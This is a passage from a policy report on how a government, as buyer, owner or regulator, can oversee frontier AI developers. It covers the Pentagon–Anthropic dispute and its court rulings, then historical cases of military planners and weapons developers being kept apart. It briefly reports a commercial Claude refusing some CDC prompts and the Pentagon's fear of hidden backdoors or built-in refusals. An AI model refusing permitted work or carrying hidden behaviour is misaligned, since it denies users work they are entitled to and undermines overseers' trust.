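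### What falls away with a commercial model

American procurement law has favoured commercial products since 1994, partly because companies that sold mainly to the public disliked the Pentagon's special rules. If a product already has a market, the government can rely on other customers to keep its price and quality reasonable. This works well for office computers, but it removes most of the ways a buyer learns how a product is developed.

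A company that trains a frontier model with private money sets its own requirements and schedule. The Pentagon has not funded the work, so it cannot withhold payment at milestones. When the government buys commercial products, it generally relies on the supplier's quality checks instead of placing inspectors in the plant, and it usually accepts a market price instead of requiring certified costs. It normally accepts the same kind of software licence as other customers, which lets it use the model but does not entitle it to the training data, checkpoints or reinforcement learning records.

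The Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements left more room for negotiation. Anthropic announced its own as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most standard procurement rules. The parties could therefore have agreed on early notice of training runs, or on visits by government experts. But the negotiations described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California were about how the Pentagon could use a finished model.

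The government still has some access. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Anthropic's model Claude for operational use, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government also learned about the company itself during the 18 months of vetting that preceded Anthropic's security clearance for classified work.

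After delivery, the buyer is in a strong position. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the delivered model or shut it down. A government can learn a good deal about how its own copy behaves, but it learns little about the model's successor, which is what a planning body most needs to know about.

### The purchasing rules in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 strengthens the government's position as a buyer mainly after delivery. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

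The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. This is a modest aim for a planner, because an agency that achieved it would still receive a model only when everyone else did.

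The White House offers companies some help with security during development, including threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking models, and staff vetting. These partnerships could bring officials closer to development teams, but only at companies that choose to join.

The strictest provision requires agencies to end their contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can allow exceptions of up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Permitted exceptions include test and evaluation arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence. These are sensible, since a government that has stopped buying a company's models may still need to know what they can do.

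### Owner, buyer and regulator

| | Owner | Buyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Control of the project and its staff | A contract | A statute |
| Stage of access | Any, including before training begins | From the design stage for a commissioned weapon; usually the finished model for commercial AI | The stages named in the law |
| What it can demand | Any information, a change of design or a halt | Whatever the supplier has agreed to provide | Whatever the law lists, even from companies that sell the government nothing |
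| What happens on refusal | The owner replaces the manager or stops the project | The buyer withholds payment, sues or chooses another supplier | The regulator seeks a fine or court order, or restricts sales if the law allows |

A government may hold all of these roles towards one company. The difference in the last row matters a great deal for oversight. A regulator keeps its right to information from a company after fining it, but a buyer that ends a contract loses any access the contract gave it, even though the company continues to train models for other customers.

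### How small a customer the Pentagon is

Horizon describes the Pentagon as a dominant buyer of military technology. A missile manufacturer with few other customers has to take the Pentagon's wishes seriously, but frontier developers have many other customers. In July 2025 Anthropic received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling.

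In August 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put the company's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July. The calculation is simple:

- $200 million over two years is an average of $100 million a year.
- $100 million divided by $65 billion is about 0.15%.
- $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day, so the entire agreement equals roughly 27 hours of revenue.

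The two figures are not strictly comparable. The $200 million is a ceiling over the whole term, so the Pentagon could have spent much less. The $65 billion is an unaudited rate that projects recent sales over a full year, and it comes from one unnamed source. But even if the true revenue were half as large, the agreement would average only about 0.3% of it.

A threat to end such a contract is therefore weak. The Pentagon has far more influence if it can also affect the company's sales to others. Anthropic told the court that all the government's measures against it could together reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This was Anthropic's own estimate as a litigant, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the agreement's ceiling.

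### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of special versions for national security. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

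In autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted on a new term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

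The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

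Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

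The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notices, under two laws, reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

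#### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

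On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling the model during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press.

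Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the statute, which did not authorise a general boycott by defence contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position. Thayer accepts that courts may review national security decisions, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

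The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a designation under section 4713 of title 41, a law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. In April the court declined to suspend it. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

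On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motive was irrelevant under this law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

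The majority had some evidence for its concern about built-in refusals. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin read the incident differently, noting that the agency was not using Claude Gov and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both rulings can stand because the courts interpreted different laws, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The Washington ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using the company's products.

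On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

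### Buying as a route to oversight

The Pentagon wanted to use a finished Anthropic model with fewer restrictions, not to oversee how the company developed its models. Anthropic argued that two of the uses this would allow were unsafe. Whoever was right, a customer that wants fewer restrictions on a product is poorly placed to judge whether the product should be limited.

The dispute could also make developers less candid. In emails to the Pentagon in January 2026, Amodei explained the proposed limits by describing Claude's capabilities, unusual cases and ways of failing, which is the sort of information a planner needs. Seven weeks later, Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's insistence on restrictions and its public statements among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. Although the government did not punish Anthropic for the private emails themselves, another company's lawyers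 might well advise it to write less. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

The Washington ruling illustrates a further weakness, which is that a buyer of commercial AI learns least about training. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could fear changes to Claude's design, and those changes would happen in training. The department can test each version before using it, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would fail to find hidden biases. If tests are not enough, access to training records would address the fear more directly than excluding the company, which protects the Pentagon from a bad model but gives it no information about what the company is building.

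A purchasing dispute can also interrupt other contacts. After the president's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models. Horizon names that agency's laboratories as possible sites for classified AI evaluations. CAISI's separate testing agreement with Anthropic remained in place, and the company briefed officials from several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company in April. Later that month, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. A testing arrangement that doesn't depend on sales is evidently more durable, although the government's interest in Mythos also did a lot to sustain these contacts.

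Purchasing could still do more for oversight. Hegseth's January order shows that the Pentagon can add the same term to every AI contract it signs. A similar order could require suppliers to report serious incidents, give notice of large training runs and let cleared experts examine selected checkpoints. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, which would be a step in this direction.

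Such terms would bind only companies that wanted Pentagon contracts. A developer that disliked the terms could give up a contract worth around 0.15% of its revenue, but it could avoid a federal reporting law only by leaving the American market.

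## What happened when military planners were separated from weapons bureaus

Armed forces have faced a version of this problem for more than a century. In each of the four cases below, planning staffs and weapons bureaus worked largely apart and something went badly wrong. The cases show how separation causes trouble, and how much of the damage came from other causes, such as lack of money, unsuitable leaders, too few factories or a bad strategy. Historians study these cases because of the failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often separation causes trouble.

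| Case | Who planned | Who controlled weapons | Link between them | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany before 1914 | Great General Staff | War Ministry and its artillery experts | Memoranda, with the Kaiser as the only referee | The war plan needed more men and shells than the ministry would provide |
| US Army, 1917–18 | General Staff | Independent supply bureaus | The staff could request action | Supply broke down in the first winter of the war |
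| German air force, 1936–41 | Luftwaffe General Staff | Technical Office | A common superior, Hermann Göring | A heavy bomber had to be able to dive |
| US Navy, 1941–43 | Fleet and submarine commands | Bureau of Ordnance | Letters and combat reports | Torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode |

### Germany before 1914

The Great General Staff in Berlin wrote Germany's war plan and revised its mobilisation plan every year. But the Prussian War Ministry controlled the army's money, size and weapons, and had to defend the military budget before the Reichstag, the national parliament. A commission of artillery officers tested new guns. The corps commanders, who helped to shape the army's doctrine, had direct access to the Kaiser, and an officer's influence depended heavily on his standing with the monarch. Nobody below the Kaiser could settle disagreements between the staff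 and the ministry.

The plan for a war on two fronts was to march through Belgium and defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize. It required guns that could destroy modern Belgian forts and enough soldiers for a very wide advance.

The German General Staff got the heavy artillery it wanted. Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief from 1891 to 1905, pressed for heavy howitzers that could travel with the field army, although many artillery officers thought they would slow it down. By 1914 the Krupp company had also built a few 42-centimetre howitzers, which helped destroy the forts around Liège that August. Germany began the war with many more mobile heavy guns than France.

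French planners had been closer to decisions about guns. Stevenson's study of field artillery describes how a committee of senior commanders, chaired by the chief of the general staff, endorsed France's new field gun in 1896. The gun had a new kind of brake that absorbed the recoil, so the crew could fire again without re-aiming. Germany adopted a field gun without such a brake the same year and later had to rebuild it. The French gun's advantage is weak evidence for the French arrangement, because the inventors withheld the details of the brake even from their own army's Artillery Committee. Closer links between planners and weapons bureaus in Berlin would hardly have revealed them. France's closer link also did not prevent it from neglecting heavy artillery.

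The General Staff was less successful in getting soldiers. In December 1912 Erich Ludendorff, who headed its section for mobilisation and deployment, drafted a memorandum asking for about 300,000 more men, including three new army corps. The war minister, Josias von Heeringen, refused the new corps. The army law of 1913 still added about 117,000 men, not counting officers and non-commissioned officers. Ludendorff soon left the staff to command a regiment.

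Historians disagree about why the ministry refused. Some stress social fears, since a larger army would need more middle-class officers and more recruits from the cities, whom conservatives considered unreliable. Others stress that the navy had taken a growing share of the budget, new taxes were unpopular, and the army lacked the barracks and instructors to absorb three corps at once. On either account, the ministry knew what the planners wanted and declined to supply it, so another channel for information would not have helped.

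Bad strategy probably explains more of Germany's defeat on the Marne in September 1914 than the staff's dispute with the ministry. Defenders of the plan later blamed the missing corps, but this is doubtful because Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, sent two corps from the west to East Prussia in late August. Extra troops would also have been hard to feed, since the armies nearest the coast were already a long way from their railheads. The separation of staff and ministry helps to explain why the strategy survived. The staff could go on planning for an army that the ministry did not intend to raise, and no official was responsible for matching the plan to the army.

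The staff also wanted larger reserves of shells than the ministry approved, and German guns were running short by late autumn 1914. But the other armies, which were organized differently, ran short too, because nearly everyone had expected a short war.

Brose (2001), in *The Kaiser's Army*, gives more weight to attitudes. He follows the debate over modern technology after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and argues that years of resistance to it seriously weakened the German army in the First World War. The victory over France kept many older officers in place and gave prestige to old tactics, including the cavalry charge. Officers with these views could serve on a general staff as easily as in a ministry, and a committee joining the two would not have changed their minds.

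### The US Army's supply crisis of 1917–18

In the United States, Congress kept planners and suppliers apart by law. The U.S. Army's *The War Department From Root To Marshall*, a chapter of an official history, describes the nineteenth-century War Department as a group of nearly independent bureaus, including the Ordnance Department, which supplied weapons. Each bureau had its own budget from Congress, and its chief could stay in office for life. When the army needed electricity for new coastal forts, at least five branches had a part in supplying or using it, and the secretary of war could spend half a day getting them to agree.

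In 1903 Secretary Elihu Root persuaded Congress to create a chief of staff and a General Staff to plan future operations and supervise the bureaus. He also wanted to merge the supply bureaus, but Congress did not do so. The bureau chiefs resented the new supervision and had allies in Congress, above all James Hay, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee. The National Defense Act of 1916 limited the General Staff essentially to war planning and barred it from interfering with the bureaus. If an officer broke this rule, his superior would lose his pay. The act also restricted the number of staff officers in Washington so tightly that only 19 were on duty there when the country entered the First World War in April 1917.

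Congress soon enlarged the staff to nearly 100 officers and gave the chief of staff precedence over all others in the army. But Newton Baker, the secretary of war, let the bureaus run themselves for most of the first year. The staff's equipment committee worked out what each unit needed and planned the buying, but could only ask the bureaus to act. Its offices were across town from the main War Department building, and critics called the staff a dead-letter office.

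Above all, the planners did not get reliable figures from the bureaus. The bureaus had five separate systems for estimating requirements, later nine, and their statistics were incompatible. Bernard Baruch of the War Industries Board, the civilian agency for economic mobilisation, complained that the War Department could not learn from its own bureaus how much toluol, an ingredient of TNT, it needed.

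The bureaus also competed with one another. By July 1917 more than 150 War Department purchasing committees were bidding for scarce goods. The adjutant general, who ran the army's paperwork, boasted to Baker that he had cornered the market in typewriters, and an arsenal commander cornered the market in leather. The General Staff had scheduled troop movements, but nobody had set priorities for freight. By December more than 45,000 railway carloads were backed up from the Atlantic ports as far as Pittsburgh and Buffalo.

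Senator George Chamberlain, who chaired the Senate's military committee, held hearings. In January 1918 he said that "the military establishment of America has fallen down" (*Crisis at the War Department*, Roads to the Great War, 2025).

#### How the Army repaired it

Baker had already begun to change course. In late December 1917 he recalled George Goethals, the retired general who had built the Panama Canal, to run the Quartermaster Corps and a new staff division for storage and traffic. On 4 March 1918 Peyton March became acting chief of staff, and on the same day President Wilson gave Baruch effective control over war industry. The Overman Act of 20 May let the president reorganise government agencies for the rest of the war, which removed the bureaus' legal protection. In August March approved a plan to put most of the Army's buying under Goethals's command. The plan left out artillery,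 aircraft and other highly technical items, so it did more to connect planners with supply than with weapons development.

A committee of three planned the new supply system and put statistics first. It wanted every bureau to send uniform figures daily, weekly and monthly, and to let the central office audit its records. Without this foundation, the committee wrote, the office "had far better not exist". The bureaus resisted and would not lend qualified staff. By the end of the war the reformers had achieved little more than a uniform method of calculating requirements. A planning body that collects measurements from several AI companies could face a similar problem, since their perplexity figures are difficult to compare.

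The bureau chiefs never accepted that they had failed. The chief of ordnance said that "not one single constructive thing" had come out of Goethals's division, and the surgeon general complained that his hospitals now received the wrong gauze. The U.S. Army's history favors the reformers and compares the bureau chiefs to the Bourbon kings, who forgot nothing and learned nothing. Its judgement of the bureaus may therefore be too harsh, but its account of incompatible records and competing buyers does not depend on that judgement.

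#### Other causes of the crisis

Lack of money cannot explain why buyers outbid one another for leather, and industrial limits explain much more than money does. The economy was unprepared for war, German submarines threatened shipping, and an unusually cold winter froze railway switches and piles of coal. Rail traffic in New York had jammed a year earlier, before the United States entered the war. Reforming the War Department could not have produced enough gun factories in a few months, and American divisions in France fought mainly with French artillery.

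Personalities also mattered, since Baker had the authority to control the bureaus from the spring of 1917 but chose not to use it. He later supported March when March did what Baker had earlier opposed. Baker's personnel rules made things worse. General Pershing could take any officers he wanted to France, and only officers outside the War Department's staff could expect promotion. Between July and the end of September, the war planning division lost over a third of its staff, leaving 24 inexperienced officers.

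Even allowing for these causes, separation explains why the bureaus bid against each other and why nobody could add up what the Army needed. The recovery in 1918 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Baruch's new powers and the end of winter also helped. The following years provide more evidence. In 1920 Congress restored the bureaus' independence, limited the General Staff to planning and coordination, and made an assistant secretary responsible for procurement. Until the mid-1930s the staff planned mobilisation without accounting for what American industry could produce, and staff officers argued that supply would have to adjust to strategy.

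Combining planning with administration can also leave planners too little time to plan. In 1901 Root appointed a board to plan a war college, but its members spent most of their time helping him run the department. In 1919 the Army's War Plans Division noted in a study that the British and Germans kept planning completely separate from administration. The US Navy's General Board, which had no administrative duties, did the long-range strategic thinking that the Army's planners neglected. An AI planning body might therefore want the right to obtain comparable figures from developers without having to supervise them day to day.

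### The Luftwaffe and the bomber that had to dive

In the German air force, planners and weapons developers both answered to Hermann Göring, who was air minister and commander-in-chief. The General Staff decided what kinds of aircraft it wanted, and the Air Ministry's Technical Office wrote the specifications and contracts for them. Ernst Udet, a First World War fighter ace and famous stunt pilot, took over the Technical Office in 1936 and became chief of air armaments on 1 February 1939. Hans Jeschonnek became chief of the Luftwaffe General Staff at the same time.

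Both men favoured dive-bombing. With the bombsights of the time, a pilot diving towards a target could bomb it much more accurately than a crew in level flight. This appealed to a country short of fuel and metal, because destroying a target should take fewer aircraft and bombs. The Air Ministry extended the idea from small aircraft to medium bombers, and then to the He 177, a long-range heavy bomber that Heinkel had begun to design in the late 1930s.

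The diving requirement was a poor fit for an aircraft that weighed about 30 tonnes loaded. Pulling out of a dive put a strain on the aircraft that required a stronger and heavier structure. Heinkel's designers had also joined its four engines in pairs, with each pair driving one propeller, mainly to reduce drag. The paired engines overheated and often caught fire. Four separate engines would have been safer but harder to reconcile with diving, and the ministry kept the requirement. Göring dropped it in September 1942, almost three years after the first flight, and the bomber remained unreliable.

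This case counts against the simplest argument for links, because the planners conveyed their wishes to the designers very effectively. The engineers' warnings about the drawbacks did not have the same effect. A link that lets planners set requirements therefore needs a way for developers to object, and someone who understands their objections. This problem would be severe in a state AI project, where planners could order developers to build what they wanted.

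Davie (2021), in *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness*, attributes the decline to the Luftwaffe's doctrine, which made the operations officer the leading figure in both command and management. Davie considers this inappropriate for a service that depended so heavily on technology and economics. On this view, the planners had too much influence over technical matters, and more separation might have helped.

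One strong rival explanation is Udet's inexperience. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, he had never managed industry, had no technical or staff training, and had no military experience above the rank of lieutenant before his rapid promotion. After he killed himself in November 1941, Erhard Milch took over his work, and German aircraft production more than tripled by 1944. Better management probably contributed, although the regime also gave aircraft more labour and materials as the war went on.

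Industrial limits also mattered. Heinkel paired the engines partly because Germany lacked a single engine that was powerful and reliable enough. German strategy also gave heavy bombers low priority. Davie describes a doctrine of rapid, short-range attacks on a neighbouring country, for which medium bombers were adequate, and the lack of a heavy bomber became serious only when the war lasted longer and reached further. Separation explains little of this, because Udet's office and the General Staff, though they worked together poorly, agreed on the requirement that damaged the He 177.

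### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and the Bureau's station at Newport, Rhode Island, had held a monopoly on developing and producing torpedoes since 1923. Submarine commanders planned their patrols around a weapon that Newport had designed, built and tested, and the Bureau judged any complaints they made about it.

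The torpedo had three serious defects, and each one concealed the next.

| Defect | Early warning | What exposed it in the war | When the Navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | A Newport test in October 1941 suggested an error of 4 feet | Shots through fishing nets, June and July 1942 | The Bureau told the fleet on 1 August 1942 |
| The magnetic exploder went off early or not at all | Newport reported unexplained early explosions in 1939 | Combat reports, once the torpedoes ran at the right depth | The Pacific Fleet switched it off in mid-1943 |
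| The contact exploder failed on a direct hit | Newport strengthened a spring in the late 1930s | A submarine's failed attack on a tanker, July 1943 | Simple repairs by September 1943 |

#### Why the tests missed the depth error

A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises as it goes deeper. But a moving torpedo also changes the pressure along its own skin. At the nose, the added pressure equals the weight of a column of seawater with this height:

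h = v² / 2g

Here v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. According to F. J. Milford's history of American torpedoes, published by the Naval Submarine League, h is 39 feet at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Near the tail, the pressure is lower than in still water. Newport had placed the depth control there, so it measured too little pressure and reacted as if the torpedo were too shallow. If the reading was e feet too shallow, the torpedo went down until

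true depth = set depth + e

For example, a torpedo set to 10 feet with an error of 6 feet would run at 16 feet. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, and its position on the test head gave it almost the same error, so it would show about 10 feet. The recorder read correctly in a tank of still water, so calibrating it there did not reveal the fault.

The depth error grew with the square of the speed and was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. A heavier explosive charge made the torpedo run deeper still. Newport had occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, a test that measured depth independently of pressure. But the nets moved in the current, and when the two measurements differed, the staff believed the depth recorder.

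*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, describes a warning from 1938. Half of a destroyer command's torpedoes failed in an exercise off California, and many came up with mud on their heads from the seabed 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

#### Eight months of complaints

Newport's October 1941 test suggested that the Mark 14 torpedo ran 4 feet too deep, but the submarine commands did not hear of it at the time. The Bureau told the whole submarine force on 29 April 1942, after complaints from patrols and another round of tests. The fleet had by then been at war for almost five months, and the Bureau's figure was still less than half the true error.

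Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Australia, measured the torpedoes' running depth himself. He risked his career by testing the weapon without specific approval, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. On 20 and 21 June, a submarine fired three torpedoes through a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Western Australia. On average, they ran 11 feet deeper than set. The Bureau dismissed the tests and suggested that Lockwood conserve his scarce torpedoes, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. He ordered more shots at a net on 18 July, and those ran deep too.

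The deadlock ended when the results reached Admiral Ernest King, who headed the Navy and had authority over both the fleet and the Bureau. After he intervened, Newport repeated the tests and agreed that the error was 10 feet. The Bureau informed the fleet on 1 August, almost eight months after Pearl Harbor and six weeks after the first net test. Captains could then compensate by setting their torpedoes to run shallower.

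By the time of the net tests, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* adds that several captains had already lost their commands for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression.

#### The secret exploder

The magnetic exploder was designed to detect a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the charge under the keel, where the hull had no armour. The Bureau tested it against a real hull only in 1926, when it sank an old submarine, and never fired another at a target ship before the war. It kept the device so secret that the fleet did not know it existed. Submarines carried a dummy version without the secret part until the summer of 1941, a few months before they had to use the real one in combat. By then Britain, Germany and Italy had their own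 magnetic exploders.

The earth's magnetic field also varies with latitude: it is nearly horizontal around the magnetic equator and steeper further north and south. An exploder that worked off Rhode Island could therefore fail in the western Pacific, and a few practice shots there would have given the Navy a chance to find this out.

Captains reported that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. Neither side could easily tell, because an early explosion seen through a periscope looks much like a hit. The Bureau proposed redesigns and new instructions, but many captains switched the magnetic exploder off once they were at sea. In 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered it switched off. The Bureau's history dates his order to 24 July, but Milford gives 24 June, and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons,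 also gives June. Submarines in the south-west Pacific, commanded by an admiral who had helped develop the exploder, kept using it for months longer.

With the magnetic device switched off, crews noticed the last defect, which was in the contact exploder. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The crew claimed 12 hits, but only torpedoes from the first two salvoes exploded, and the tanker stayed afloat. The captain kept one torpedo for examination. The exploder came from slower torpedoes, and a direct hit at 46 knots produced nearly twice the force that it did at their speed, enough to bend the guides of the firing pin.

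This time the two sides worked on the problem simultaneously. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads on steel plates, while the Bureau fired at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. They reached the same diagnosis. The submariners made the firing pin lighter, the Bureau made its spring stronger, and the Navy adopted both changes. The repair took weeks, whereas the Bureau had taken almost eight months to accept the depth error.

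#### Money, secrecy and distance

Tight peacetime budgets explain part of the failure. The Navy's budget averaged less than $350 million a year between 1923 and 1934. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so officers took a risk if they destroyed one in a test. But budget cuts hurt the magnetic exploder less than other underwater weapons, and the crucial depth test needed only three torpedoes and a fishing net. William Blandy, who headed the Bureau during these years, wrote in a rebuke to Newport that much of the testing "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even with peacetime funding.

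The technical problem was also harder than it looks in hindsight. Each defect hid another, and the statistics reaching the Bureau were encouraging. A report from the Pearl Harbor command in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains claimed hits with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with under 10%, so it was reasonable to suspect bad aim. Germany's navy had almost the same combination of depth, magnetic and contact faults, and it tried and punished four senior officers.

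The Naval Submarine League's dissenting article, *A New Perspective*, defends the Bureau on the grounds that it developed much better exploders later in the war. The documents the article cites date mostly from October 1944 and 1945. They show that the Bureau learned from the failures, but they do not explain the delay of 1941–43, which the article itself calls a colossal failure.

Separation better explains why the faults lasted so long than why they existed. Milford stresses Newport's isolation from the rest of American engineering, which politicians and workers had encouraged to keep jobs in New England. Secrecy did not require that isolation, since the same Bureau brought private firms into comparably secret work on devices for aiming ships' guns. With no outside engineers and little contact with users, the people at Newport had no one to question the recorder or ask how the exploder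 would behave near the equator.

The depth dispute was resolved because the people who depended on the weapon made an independent measurement, and a superior could order the Bureau to repeat it. Complaints alone had not been enough. An AI planning body that receives only a developer's own test results is in much the same position as the submarine captains before June 1942. It would need access to test the model by a different method, and someone with the authority to make the developer respond.

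## What happened when planners and weapons developers were formally linked

In the late 1930s, British air force officers worked regularly with the inventors of radar, years before they had to use it in combat. American submarine captains had no such contact with the designers of their torpedoes. During the war, a narrow and secret link connected the developers of the atomic bomb to military leaders, and after the war Congress created a much broader one by law.

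### Radar and the Royal Air Force, 1935–40

In the early 1930s nobody had a reliable way to find bombers in time to stop them. Listening devices gave only a few minutes' warning, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) could not keep fighters in the air all day in case of a raid. In 1934 the Air Ministry chose Henry Tizard, a chemist who had been a test pilot in the First World War, to chair a small committee of scientists on air defence. The committee could only give advice, but its advice reached someone who could act on it. Its secretary, A. P. Rowe, was a ministry official, and Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the RAF's research, followed its work.

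The ministry had wondered whether a beam of radio waves could disable an aircraft. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, to do the calculation. Wilkins found that such a beam would need far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of an ordinary radio signal to reveal its presence. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes how Rowe asked for more technical detail, which impressed Dowding, and how officials proposed a £10,000 grant, conditional on a successful demonstration.

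On 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew near a BBC transmitter at Daventry while the scientists watched a receiver a few miles away. The receiver picked up the BBC's signal both directly and as a reflection from the aircraft. The two waves strengthened each other when in step and partly cancelled when out of step, so the combined signal rose and fell as the bomber moved. According to the Royal Society (2019), the team followed the aircraft for several miles.

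The trial revealed that an aircraft was there but not how far away it was. The working system measured distance by sending out short pulses and timing the echoes:

R = ct / 2

Here R is the distance to the aircraft, t is the time until the echo returns, and c is the speed of radio waves, about 300,000 km per second. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. If the echo returns after half a millisecond, the aircraft is 75 km away. Penley reports in *Early Radar History* that the government authorised five stations and that the first, at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast, was working by August 1936. The five grew into Chain Home, a line of early-warning stations along the coast.

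### The Biggin Hill exercises

A warning would not stop a raid unless someone on the ground could guide fighters to the bombers. Purbeck Radar attributes Tizard's early grasp of this to his experience as a pilot. In 1936 he persuaded the RAF to practise interception at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London. The radar chain was far from complete, so the experimenters tracked practice bombers by other means and gave controllers the positions as if they had come from radar.

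The controllers had to work out where to send a fighter so that it would meet a moving bomber. Calculating the course with instruments took too long, and Tizard suggested a rule that a controller could apply by eye:

1. Draw a straight line from the fighter to the bomber, and call its length d.
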